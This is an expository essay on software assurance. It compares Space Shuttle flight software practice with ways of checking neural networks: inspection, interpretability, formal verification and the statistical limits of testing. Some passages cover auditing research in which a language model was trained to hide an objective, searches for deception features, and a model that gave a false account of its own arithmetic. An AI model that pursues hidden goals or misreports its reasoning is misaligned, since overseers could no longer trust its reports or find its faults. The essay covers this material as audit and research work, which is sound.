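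A counter-reply is that a reviewer can find an omission more easily in a text than in a dataset. In the GPS change, for example, the requirements sometimes gave values for several variables if a condition held, but none if it did not. The requirements writers assumed that the missing values would not matter, but some of the variables were flags that other software would read. A reviewer who knows to look for an "if" without an "else" can see it on the page, whereas a million street scenes with nobody in a wheelchair look much like a million with fifty wheelchair users.

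This seems right, but the advantage of text is limited. Experienced analysts using the usual review missed 26 of the 30 problems that the formal method found on its first pass, even though the omissions were visible in the text. Text also gives little help when the missing item is a fact about the world. For example, rereading the specification for Apollo's engine monitor would not have revealed that someone had decided to arm the engine late. And developers of machine-learned systems can recover part of the advantage by writing down the operating domain. If they list "wheelchair user", a program can count the matching images and report that there are none. But if nobody thought to list it, the dataset's reviewer, like the reviewer of the Apollo specification, has nothing to show that it is missing.

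Shaw's paper, the text of a keynote address to software engineers in July 2026, is probably the strongest current case for treating the two kinds of system together. She argues that real specifications are incomplete, change over time, and vary in rigor. Much of what determines whether software is good enough exists only in people's heads or in habits that nobody thinks to mention. She would therefore ask how confident people should be that software is fit for its purpose, instead of whether it is correct. The confidence they need depends on how serious a failure would be and on whether someone is likely to notice a problem in time to step in.

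In place of a specification, Shaw proposes a "credential", a list of entries that each give an attribute, a value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. For the airport sign detector, with invented test results, part of a credential might be:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed signs | At most 2 in 10,000 | Not applicable | Requirement |
| Missed signs | 1 in 10,000 | High | Tests in daylight |
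| Missed signs | 40 in 10,000 | Low | A few tests in fog |

The list clearly shows that the detector is not ready for fog and that the team does not know how badly it performs there. The list can combine proofs, measurements and expert opinions, so it suits both conventional programs and learned components.

Shaw is mainly concerned with AI that writes software, but she also considers machine learning inherently limited because its statistical basis cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. Pai's method offers more hope because it turns a safety objective into an error rate that a team can test for. The disagreement is partly about how severe the consequences of failure are. Pai's system backs up a pilot who is already watching for signs, and the safety assessment rates the loss of its warning as minor. A rate of 2 in 10,000 would be far too high if nothing else could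 prevent a collision after a missed sign.

Shaw's proposal also shows where the argument from missing specifications overstates the specification's importance. A conventional specification may have many gaps, but a programmer can write code that handles the cases it covers as specified. Developers of a learned component can have a clear rule, such as never missing a sign at 20 metres, but they cannot write it into the weights. They can only train, measure and train again. They can fill in a long credential for a general assistant, but few of the entries that matter most to users would deserve a high credibility. Shaw leaves open how to choose methods that would raise it and how much confidence a given budget can buy.

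## Size, code inspection and the argument from scale

Much of the confidence in the Shuttle's code came from people reading it. In *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (1984), Spector and Gifford interviewed Jack Clemons, who managed PASS development and verification at IBM. He said IBM assigned every module to a particular verification analyst so that somebody could vouch for each one. About 100 people were writing code at the time and about 80 were verifying it. Together they could know all 420,000 lines well, though no one person could.

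Rough arithmetic shows why size mattered. A team that inspects 150 lines an hour for four hours a day would need about 700 working days to read all of PASS, and 75 days to read the 45,000 lines that an average release changed. Several teams working in parallel could inspect those changes in a few weeks. One team would need more than 300 years to read a program of 50 million lines.

### Tracing code to requirements

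Spector asked whether he could point to any requirement on any page and learn how IBM had checked it. Clemons said yes, and that he could produce a general test specification, perhaps four or five written procedures, the test cases and the reports on them. IBM's analysts also ran a program that listed every difference between the new code and the old, and had to match each difference to an approved change request, a discrepancy report or some other authorisation. By the 1990s, according to Fishman, a database held the history of every line, including why someone had changed it and which specification described the change.

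Tests written from the requirements can reveal that a function is missing or wrong, but they usually miss code that does something the requirements don't call for. Clemons called such additions programmer "creativity". To find them, someone has to read the code and ask what each part is for.

Leveson attributes some of this discipline to the Shuttle's scarce memory, which she says kept NASA from adding features freely and forced engineers to divide the program into pieces small enough to load one at a time. Caution about change also kept the program simple. For example, two astronauts could open the same display on two screens and use the same software at once, which might have broken the link between the synchronised computers. NASA wanted protection against this, but agreed with IBM that redesigning the display software would be riskier than relying on the crew to coordinate.

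Scarce memory also did some harm. To save space, programmers stored numbers in single precision, with fewer digits, unless the requirements specified otherwise. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) criticised the programme for keeping this habit after the computers' memory had more than doubled.

### How an inspection worked

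IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a general manual rather than the Shuttle team's own, gives the job of running an inspection to a moderator, who schedules it, invites the participants, controls the meeting and handles the follow-up. The Shuttle team's practice became stricter over the years, but an inspection went roughly like this:

1. The programmer writes the code from a detailed design and records its connections to other modules on a form, so that everyone works from the same description.
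2. The verification analyst studies the requirements and writes test procedures before looking at the code, so that the code does not influence the analyst's idea of what it should do.
3. The participants go through the code and compare it with the design. For each connection to another module they check the names, units and ranges of the variables, how often the program updates them, and whether it sets them up and clears them properly.
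4. They also ask how each loop ends, and what happens to a module that needs several passes to finish its work.
5. The programmer corrects the errors, the moderator follows up, and the analyst adds tests for anything in the code that looked risky.

Inspectors reading the coded version of Apollo's engine monitor might notice that the program never resets the stored velocity between burns, so the first reading of a new burn would give a false gain in velocity. They could find this error by asking where each variable gets its first value, even though a tester who restarted the simulation before every burn would never see it.

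The National Research Council reports that IBM's internal checks found about 80 percent of errors before the team built a release and 98 percent before the software was first released. These figures cover all of IBM's checks, so the share that inspection found must be smaller. Clemons offers the best separate evidence on inspection. In the departments that verified guidance, navigation and control, more than half of the discrepancy reports came from reading code. These departments also found many more problems per person than one that did not inspect code, although that department's software may have had fewer errors. Clemons considered inspection much cheaper than running test cases and said that if he could start again, he would make it mandatory for the whole programme.

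Fishman's figure of 99.9 percent, published three years after the council's 98 percent, would mean that the share of errors IBM missed had fallen from one in 50 to one in 1,000. That improvement seems too large to take at face value. The two sources may have counted at different points, and some errors in the newest releases were probably still undiscovered.

Inspection also missed some kinds of problems. The council found that inspectors mainly compared two descriptions of the same module, such as its requirements and its design, and rarely asked whether the requirements suited the hardware. They paid little attention to equipment failures and crew mistakes. In 1992, when the Shuttle Endeavour was chasing a stranded Intelsat satellite, a routine for calculating its approach failed to converge on an answer because it mixed single-precision and double-precision numbers. The requirements had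 specified the precision of those numbers, so the code met the requirements and passed every test before the flight.

### What the argument from scale claims

The argument that nobody can do this for a neural network runs as follows:

1. To inspect something, people need parts whose meaning they can judge separately.
2. A modern network has anywhere from millions to about a trillion weights, and none of them has a meaning of its own.
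3. Therefore nobody can inspect a modern network.

The second premise makes one claim about number and another about structure, and the argument rests mostly on the claim about structure. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, but conventional software has also grown far beyond what one person can read, and engineers still assure it. Goodloe explains that in civil aviation, they show how the result of each step from requirements to code follows from the one before. They also avoid programming techniques that make the program harder to analyse, such as letting a function call itself. If the parts are well separated, a larger system has more parts to check, but each part need not be any harder to understand.

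Dividing a system into parts creates a risk of errors where the parts meet. Shuttle inspectors did not look beyond the written descriptions of connections to other contractors' software. The independent contractor that checked the programme's work later wrote four reports of potentially fatal problems between PASS and the backup program, one of which could have shut down all the main engines.

A neural network's structure can make it hard to understand even when it has few enough weights to read. Some of the collision-avoidance networks that replace a table of advice have five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Each has 13,305 weights, including the constants, and would fit into about an eighth of an early Shuttle computer's memory at one word per weight. Someone could print the weights on 30 pages, read them in a day and still have almost no idea when the network advises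 a left turn.

One reason is that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Take a unit with one input $x$, an incoming weight $w$, a constant $b$ and an outgoing weight $a$. For any positive number $k$,

$$a\,\max(0,\,wx+b)=\frac{a}{k}\,\max(0,\,kwx+kb).$$

Where one network has an incoming weight of 0.3, another that behaves identically can have 0.6 or 300. The order of the units is also arbitrary, so the eight units of the neural engine monitor can be arranged in 40,320 ways without changing its output. Because the right value for one weight depends on all the others, a reviewer cannot usefully check the 0.3 by itself, the way an inspector could check the grace period in the coded monitor.

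Programmers can also write the same function in many ways, including some that nobody else can follow. PASS was readable because people chose its names, units and divisions for other readers, and inspectors objected when they couldn't follow something. An ordinary training objective scores only the network's outputs, so it does not reward readable structure inside the network.

The argument's conclusion is still too broad, because a team can inspect more than the weights. The training program is ordinary code. If a bug attached each label in the engine monitor's data to the next record, an inspection could catch it in the few lines that pair labels with records. Each record also has its own meaning, so people can check whether its label is right. They could perhaps check every record for an engine monitor and a large sample for a pedestrian detector, but they can read only a tiny fraction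 of the text that general-purpose models learn from.

Traceability works for learned components in only one direction. A team can trace a requirement such as "detect wheelchair users" to the images that represent it and the tests that measure it, but nobody can start from a group of weights and show which requirement it serves, as they could with a line of code. The comparison program that IBM's analysts used would not help either, because retraining can change every weight and a list of the differences would not show which changes matter.

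### Why covering the network says little

Aviation engineers also check whether their tests have left any code unexamined. Goodloe describes modified condition/decision coverage, the rule for the most critical software in civil aircraft. The tests must use every entry and exit point in the program, produce every outcome of each decision, and make each condition within a decision both true and false. The standard definition also requires testers to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

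The coded engine monitor makes one decision, which is whether to send the off command. It sends the command if $t > T$ and $\Delta v < c$. Three tests satisfy the rule. In one, both conditions hold and the monitor sends the command. In each of the other two, one condition fails and the engine stays on. If the program contained another condition that the tests from the requirements didn't exercise, the team would have to find out whether a requirement was missing or the code should not be there.

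The neural version's code decides only whether each unit's total is negative and whether the final number is above one half. Two well-chosen records could exercise every decision, even if the weights were random, so full coverage would not show whether the network had learned to recognise a failed engine.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *DeepXplore* that code coverage means little for image networks. Ten test images executed all of the code but activated at most about a third of the units. They proposed measuring "neuron coverage" instead, the share of units that at least one test input activates above a chosen level. Many researchers adopted the idea and devised finer versions of it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage. These inputs exposed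 fewer errors, looked less natural and produced a narrower range of outputs. Goodloe also considers activating every neuron not very meaningful, though not difficult.

Neuron coverage fails because the units in a network do not correspond to distinct cases the way branches in a program do. A programmer writes an "if" because the situations on either side need different responses, so testing both sides makes sense. A unit may be active for thousands of unrelated inputs, and its effect depends on which other units are active.

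A tester could try to cover the combinations instead. The engine monitor's eight units can be on or off in 256 combinations, of which at most 219 can occur with five inputs. For each combination, the network reduces to a single weighted sum, so an engineer could rewrite the whole monitor as at most 219 ordinary rules and inspect those. Size does matter for this method. For the 300-unit network, the number of conceivable combinations has 91 digits. Most of them cannot occur with only five inputs, but those that can are still far too many for people to read.

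### Interpretability as a replacement for reading

Even if people can't read a network's weights directly, they might find another way to learn how it reaches its answers. Goodloe doubts that such explanations would improve assurance much. A recorder like an aircraft's "black box" would help investigators after an accident, and technical details would help developers debug, but explanations for users might lead them to trust the system more than they should.

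Interpretability research on language models aims for something closer to code inspection, which is to identify the steps of the computation. The units of a language model are hard to label because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the activity of many units as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. They name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. They can then trace which features influenced which others in producing the answer to a particular prompt, and test the traced influences by changing a feature and observing how the model responds.

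Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this approach on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing these with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model worked out the state first. They also traced how it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the addition, the model instead described carrying the one, as taught in school, so asking a model to explain itself is no substitute for inspecting it.

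The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only a small part of what the model was doing. The features never reproduce the original activity exactly, so some of it always goes undescribed. The researchers also chose the prompts, and a different selection could have given a different share, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model they could explain. IBM's inspectors, by contrast, could account for every changed line.

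Developers can also try to make the network itself more readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it, they could isolate a handful of connected units and describe what each did. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Leveson attributes a similar effect to scarce memory, although here the researchers imposed the scarcity on purpose. However, such sparse models need much more computing to reach a given level of ability, and the ones in the study were far smaller than the models people use for everyday work.

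For assurance, it matters most whether interpretability can show that a model will not do something. Ordinary code sometimes allows this. After an earlier error involving numerical precision, the independent contractor on the Shuttle built a tool that searched PASS for assignments mixing single and double precision, and it found more than 3,400. Anyone could define the pattern exactly and search every line for it, so the engineers knew where they had to look. (To save money, the programme limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which left out the routine that later failed on Endeavour.)

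Nobody has a comparable search for "plans to deceive the user" in a language model. Researchers learn something definite if they find a feature connected with deception and can change the model's behaviour through it. But if they find none, the model may still represent deception in a way their method missed, or only in response to prompts they did not try. Similarly, researchers might discover that a pedestrian detector relies on seeing a pavement, which would be valuable to know, but they could not conclude that it has no other faults.

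In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective without revealing it, and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using methods that included interpretability and searches of the training data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. This is encouraging evidence that such access helps. But the teams knew there was something to find, and reviewers of a new model would not. If those reviewers found nothing, they would not know whether the model was sound or their methods had missed the problem.

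## Mathematical proof about neural networks

A proof can sometimes settle a question about a network that nobody could settle by reading its weights. Like a code inspection, it can reveal problems that tests would miss, because it covers untested inputs. But it covers only the properties that someone has thought to specify.

The question has to take a particular form. Let $f$ be the function the network computes, $X$ a region of possible inputs and $Y$ a set of acceptable outputs. The property to prove is

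$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

For the neural engine monitor, $X$ could contain every input in which ten seconds have passed since ignition and all four velocity readings are in the normal range. $Y$ would contain every value of $p$ up to one half, which are the values that keep the engine on. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. It proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists.

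### A network with two units

Take a network with one input $x$, two units and one output $y$:

$$h_1=\max(0,x), \qquad h_2=\max(0,-x), \qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.

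In fact $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the method handles $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, as if both could equal 1 at once, although one of them is always zero. The engineer can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x$ is at least 0, then $h_2=0$ and $y$ lies between 0 and 1. If $x$ is at most 0, then $h_1=0$ and $y$ again lies between 0 and 1. Together, the two cases prove the property.

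Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use a network with these equations as an example in *Reluplex*. They describe its output as always equal to its input, which is wrong for negative inputs. The error is harmless because they only use inputs from 0 to 1, but it suggests that people can misjudge how even two units behave.

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly, because every unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Depth makes this worse, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, which leaves more units undecided.

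Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was always fast would also solve a huge family of other hard problems fast. Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, a single unit can compute

$$1-\max(0,\,1-(a+b+c)),$$

which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each condition in the puzzle, the sum of the results can reach the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a fast method for all such puzzles, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is a statement about the worst case, though, and the networks that engineers care about may be easier.

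### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally relied on a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers worried that the table would not fit on certified aircraft computers, so they trained 45 small networks to replace it, which together take up less than three megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 units and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

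Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the network could still give bad advice for inputs between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues tried to check those inputs too with Reluplex, a tool that avoids splitting units into cases where it can. It starts from trial values that may break the rule for some units, repairs those units one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Often, once the tool had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds settled the rest.

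The researchers tried ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 11 hours |
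| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The last counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. One proof not shown here took 50 hours for a single network.

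Progress since then has been fast. An annual competition for verification tools still uses the ten properties, posed as 186 questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The tools ran on graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain.

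None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will not collide, which depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move between one piece of advice and the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with equations of flight. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which following the networks' advice led to a collision. So engineers could have proved many sensible properties of these networks, and the system could still have failed to prevent collisions.

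### Larger networks

The 2026 competition's main track contained 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winning tool answered 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, counting both proofs and counterexamples. Researchers choose the questions, and some deliberately leave out the easy ones, so this figure is not a success rate for networks in general.

Whether a tool can verify a network depends on how many input numbers vary, as well as on the network's size. The best tools solved 20 of 21 problems about image generators with up to 68 million weights, where only five input numbers varied. For two image classifiers with at most 3.8 million weights, the best tool solved 160 of 200 problems, because the input was a small colour picture with 3,072 numbers. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives a tool 32 smaller regions to check, while halving the ranges of 3,072 inputs would give a number of regions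 with 925 digits. This weakens the argument from scale a little, since a large network with few varying inputs can be easier to verify than a smaller one that takes pictures as input.

The picture questions are about whether the label stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. Developers can train networks to make this easier to prove, but doing so makes them less accurate. One network was trained to keep its label when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. It labelled 57 percent of the test pictures correctly, and the winning tool could prove the correct label stable for 35 percent. Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90 percent of the same pictures correctly, but without that guarantee. If a pedestrian detector gained provable stability but missed more people, it would not obviously be safer.

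The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, so a model with a trillion would be about 7,000 times as large. The competition also included two transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers who proposed them shrank them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights so that the tools might be able to verify them.

Verification tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect answer, or missing counterexample, for the winning tool and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The runner-up had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. But when the right answer is not known in advance, a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. The Shuttle programme had the same problem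 with its ground software.

Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the network that runs on the aircraft. Many tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, and near a boundary rounding can change the answer. Mixed precision made a Shuttle routine fail in 1992. A team would therefore need either to use a tool that accounts for rounding on the actual hardware or to prove a property with some margin for rounding error.

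### Shorter proofs from a better understanding

One way to prove properties of transformers is to use interpretability to shorten the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can establish each model's accuracy by trying them all. This cannot be done for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, the number of possible 1,000-piece prompts has about 4,700 digits.

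The researchers then worked out how the models found the largest number. Each model gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next one down, and copies what it has weighted most heavily. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Knowing this, the researchers could check only inputs with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about the rest. They tried 102 ways of constructing a proof, and three of them show the trade-off:

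| Method | Operations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's parts separately and ignore order | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The models are the same in every row, and only how much the proof can establish changes. The first shortcut is well worth taking, since it makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the bound by 25 points.

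Gross and colleagues blame "compounding structureless errors". Some of what the weights do looks like noise. If nobody knows how the noise in different parts combines, the proof has to cover the worst combination, much as the interval method did with the two units. One of their shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million, far below the one in 64 expected from guessing. Larger models have many more parts in which such errors can build up.

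Still, these proofs avoid a weakness of ordinary interpretability, where a convincing explanation may leave out something important. In these proofs, anything the explanation leaves out lowers the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations for accuracy and simplicity, whatever technique produced them. Wu and colleagues (2024) applied it to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations. For one such task, they proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they had trained. These are all toy problems with an exact right answer, and 95 percent accuracy still allows up to one input in 20 to fail, possibly including the ones that matter most.

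### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the most ambitious plan for using proof, which covers an AI system's effects on the world. Developers would build a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. They would also build a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm will never occur.

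Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu had this structure on a small scale, with the equations of flight as the world model and a minimum distance between aircraft as the specification. The 2026 competition included other small examples that combined a controller with a model of the machine it controls. In each one, another network marks a set of states as safe. The tools had to prove or refute that every marked state obeys the safety limits and that the controller always moves the machine from one marked state to another. If both hold, a machine that starts in a marked state stays within the limits indefinitely. Three tools each proved six of the 12 claims of this kind and refuted the other six. The machine models had only two to six variables, such as position and speed.

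Critics object that the proof is easier than the world model and the specification, where the plan is likely to fail. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Engineers have good equations for aircraft, but nobody has equations that predict what a new molecule will do in a human body or how a million people will react to a persuasive message. Harms of these kinds are the ones people most want to rule out. The specification is no easier to write, since "harm" is as hard to define for a general assistant as "a correct answer" is.

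Supporters can reply that a world model can be deliberately cautious, allowing for any outcome scientists cannot rule out instead of predicting everything, and that AI systems could help write it. This caution works well when the system has a safe action to fall back on, such as keeping two aircraft far apart. But for a general assistant, a model that allowed for every possible reaction to a sentence would probably forbid nearly every sentence. The proposal therefore looks most promising for systems with a limited job in a well-understood setting, which is also where the Shuttle's methods worked.

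The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs against them. Other researchers use models to write conventional programs together with proofs, which avoids having to prove anything about the network. No published work appears to give a guarantee of the proposed kind for a general-purpose model acting in the open world.

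### Choosing what to prove

NASA researchers treat proof as one kind of evidence among several. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists formal methods alongside evidence about the requirements, the data, the model's performance and its integration into the aircraft, but does not say how much evidence is enough.

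One reason to want the other kinds is that a provable property may be a poor substitute for the one people care about. Some of the competition's problems are about whether a small classifier can recognise sentences of a given kind, such as those asking a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers reword each sentence in various ways, a separate language model turns each version into a list of numbers, and the researchers draw the smallest box that contains all the lists. The tool then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

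Even experts can choose the wrong property to verify. The researchers who checked ACAS Xu in 2017 expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and slow, but this was false for 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that people later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. That judgement may well be right, but NASA's officials also found reasons to accept the eroded booster seals after the erosion had appeared. A verification tool cannot determine whether the property was too strict or people are excusing a faulty network.

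## Simulation, testing and what they can demonstrate

Nobody ever proved PASS correct as a whole, so much of what NASA and IBM knew about it came from running it. Tomayko reports that the software for the first flight had to pass 1,020 tests by IBM's verification group. But Shuttle testing was never exhaustive. After discovering the dangerous error of July 1986, which mixed ascent and entry software during an abort, the testers decided to test more situations in which something had already gone wrong. In notes that Orr published, they wrote that the possible scenarios "are unlimited" and that they could simulate only some of them. They asked NASA to help choose which.

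### How the programme tested PASS

Testers began with small pieces of a release and worked up to the whole. NASA's requirements of 1991, which the National Research Council reprinted, describe roughly these stages:

| Stage | What the testers checked |
|---|---|
| Unit | The equations, logical paths and ranges of values in one piece of code |
| Module | The module's inputs and outputs |
| System | Whether the functions worked together, with the right timing, through a mission |
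| Functional verification | Whether each change did what its requirements said |
| Performance verification | How the release performed once it contained every approved change |
| Mission | How the final version performed with the data for a particular flight |

A separate group took over from the programmers for functional verification. They specified each test's inputs and expected outputs, including what the crew's screens should show at various points. They preferred to use real flight computers connected to larger machines that simulated the rest of the vehicle. Tomayko explains that they could freeze a flight computer mid-test to inspect its intermediate results or alter its memory.

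The Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory in Houston simulated flight more closely. It contained a full-size copy of the orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, but without the skin, wings or landing gear. According to NASA's *Avionics Systems Laboratory/Building 16 Historical Documentation* (2010), the flight deck had all its control panels, and other equipment simulated the engines, boosters, vehicle motion and the opening of a hatch. Engineers could run a mission from before launch until the orbiter stopped on the runway, and introduce faults along the way. Gregory Blackburn, who had worked there for almost 30 years, called it a test rig "as close to flight as possible" in NASA's *Johnson Space Center Facilities Oral History Project* (2009).

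Before each test, engineers used separate simulations to predict the results, and they investigated any results that differed from the predictions. They also ran PASS and the backup program through identical ascents and descents and compared the two at key points. This comparison was a useful check, but both programs came from the same requirements, so an error in the requirements could produce the same wrong result in both.

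The laboratory also had to match the vehicles as they changed. When regular missions began in 1982, technicians made more than 10,000 wiring changes over three months. NASA later upgraded its orbiters one at a time, and the laboratory kept the old equipment running beside the new until the last upgrade was complete.

Crews trained in a different simulator. NASA did not count it as a formal verification tool, but it exposed four of the 17 potentially fatal errors on Orr's list, compared with two for the integration laboratory. In September 1981, for instance, a fuel spill had delayed the second flight, and the crew spent some of the extra time practising an emergency landing in Spain. During the exercise, all four PASS computers froze because of an error that none of the 1,020 tests had revealed. Two simulated engine failures about a second apart had restarted a routine before it finished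 its previous run, and the program had jumped into unrelated code.

Testers were also short of machine time. Before the first flight, the developers and testers of both PASS and the backup shared equipment that could run either three tests on one flight computer each or one test on three computers together. Orr had to check the software that calibrated the Shuttle's motion sensors on the ground. One calibration took six hours on the vehicle and 18 hours in the test environment. He had only three hours each weekend, so one run took six or seven weeks. The team could not run six three-computer tests at once until NASA finished upgrading the flight computers in 1991.

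### Faults that testers missed

More machine time would not have been enough, because a test can execute faulty code without anyone noticing the fault. In April 1986, for example, engineers found that if the crew typed an invalid actuator number, PASS displayed the correct warning but also overwrote tables belonging to other parts of the software. Programmers had tested both paths through the code but recorded only what happened inside the module, and the verification group had checked the warning, which was correct.

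A simulator can also fail to reproduce the situation that matters. Engineers tried to reproduce the July 1986 error realistically, but the simulated Shuttle went out of control too early because their aerodynamic models were imprecise for that part of an abort and the simulator could not imitate a pilot flying manually. They had found the error only because a tester, to save machine time, had ordered a change of flight phase while the main engines were still burning. On a real flight that would have been catastrophic. An unrealistic test can therefore be worth running, even though it provides little evidence of how often a failure will occur.

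Running the software also caught mistakes that inspection had missed. In 1982 programmers replaced a fixed limit of 0.05 g in the abort software with a value that NASA could adjust for each mission. Someone supplied 1.61, which is the same acceleration in feet per second squared, and PASS read it as 1.61 g. Because the change looked so simple, the team had inspected it but not tested it. A crew in training ran into the error that October, and the integration laboratory found it the next day.

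### What a run of successes can prove

For these reasons, a particular test may miss a particular fault. The number of trials also limits what even perfect tests can demonstrate.

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of real use. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, set this probability to 5 percent:

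$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

No software error destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. On its own, that record shows with 95 percent confidence only that the risk of such a loss was below about 1 in 45 per flight. Demonstrating the 1 in 4,400 in NASA's risk assessment at the same confidence level would have taken 13,200 flights without such a loss, or almost 3,000 years at the rate the Shuttle flew.

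Even 1 in 45 is generous, because the 135 flights did not all test the same software. According to Tomayko, more than half of the modules in PASS changed during the first 12 flights. Hardly any flight used the abort software, which contained several of the dangerous errors.

In a 1996 study, the National Research Council considered targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, a team would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years. If the team found and fixed a failure, the software would be a new version and, strictly speaking, the count would start again.

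Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also explained why combining three separately written programs would not get around the problem. Testing each program to a level of one failure in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours. The chance that all three fail in the same hour would then be one in a billion, but only if the programs fail independently. Different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that they had not would take as much testing as the team was trying to avoid.

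Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone who begins with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate should believe after watching it run for $t$ hours without a failure. On one simple way of representing that ignorance, the probability that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing is

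$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

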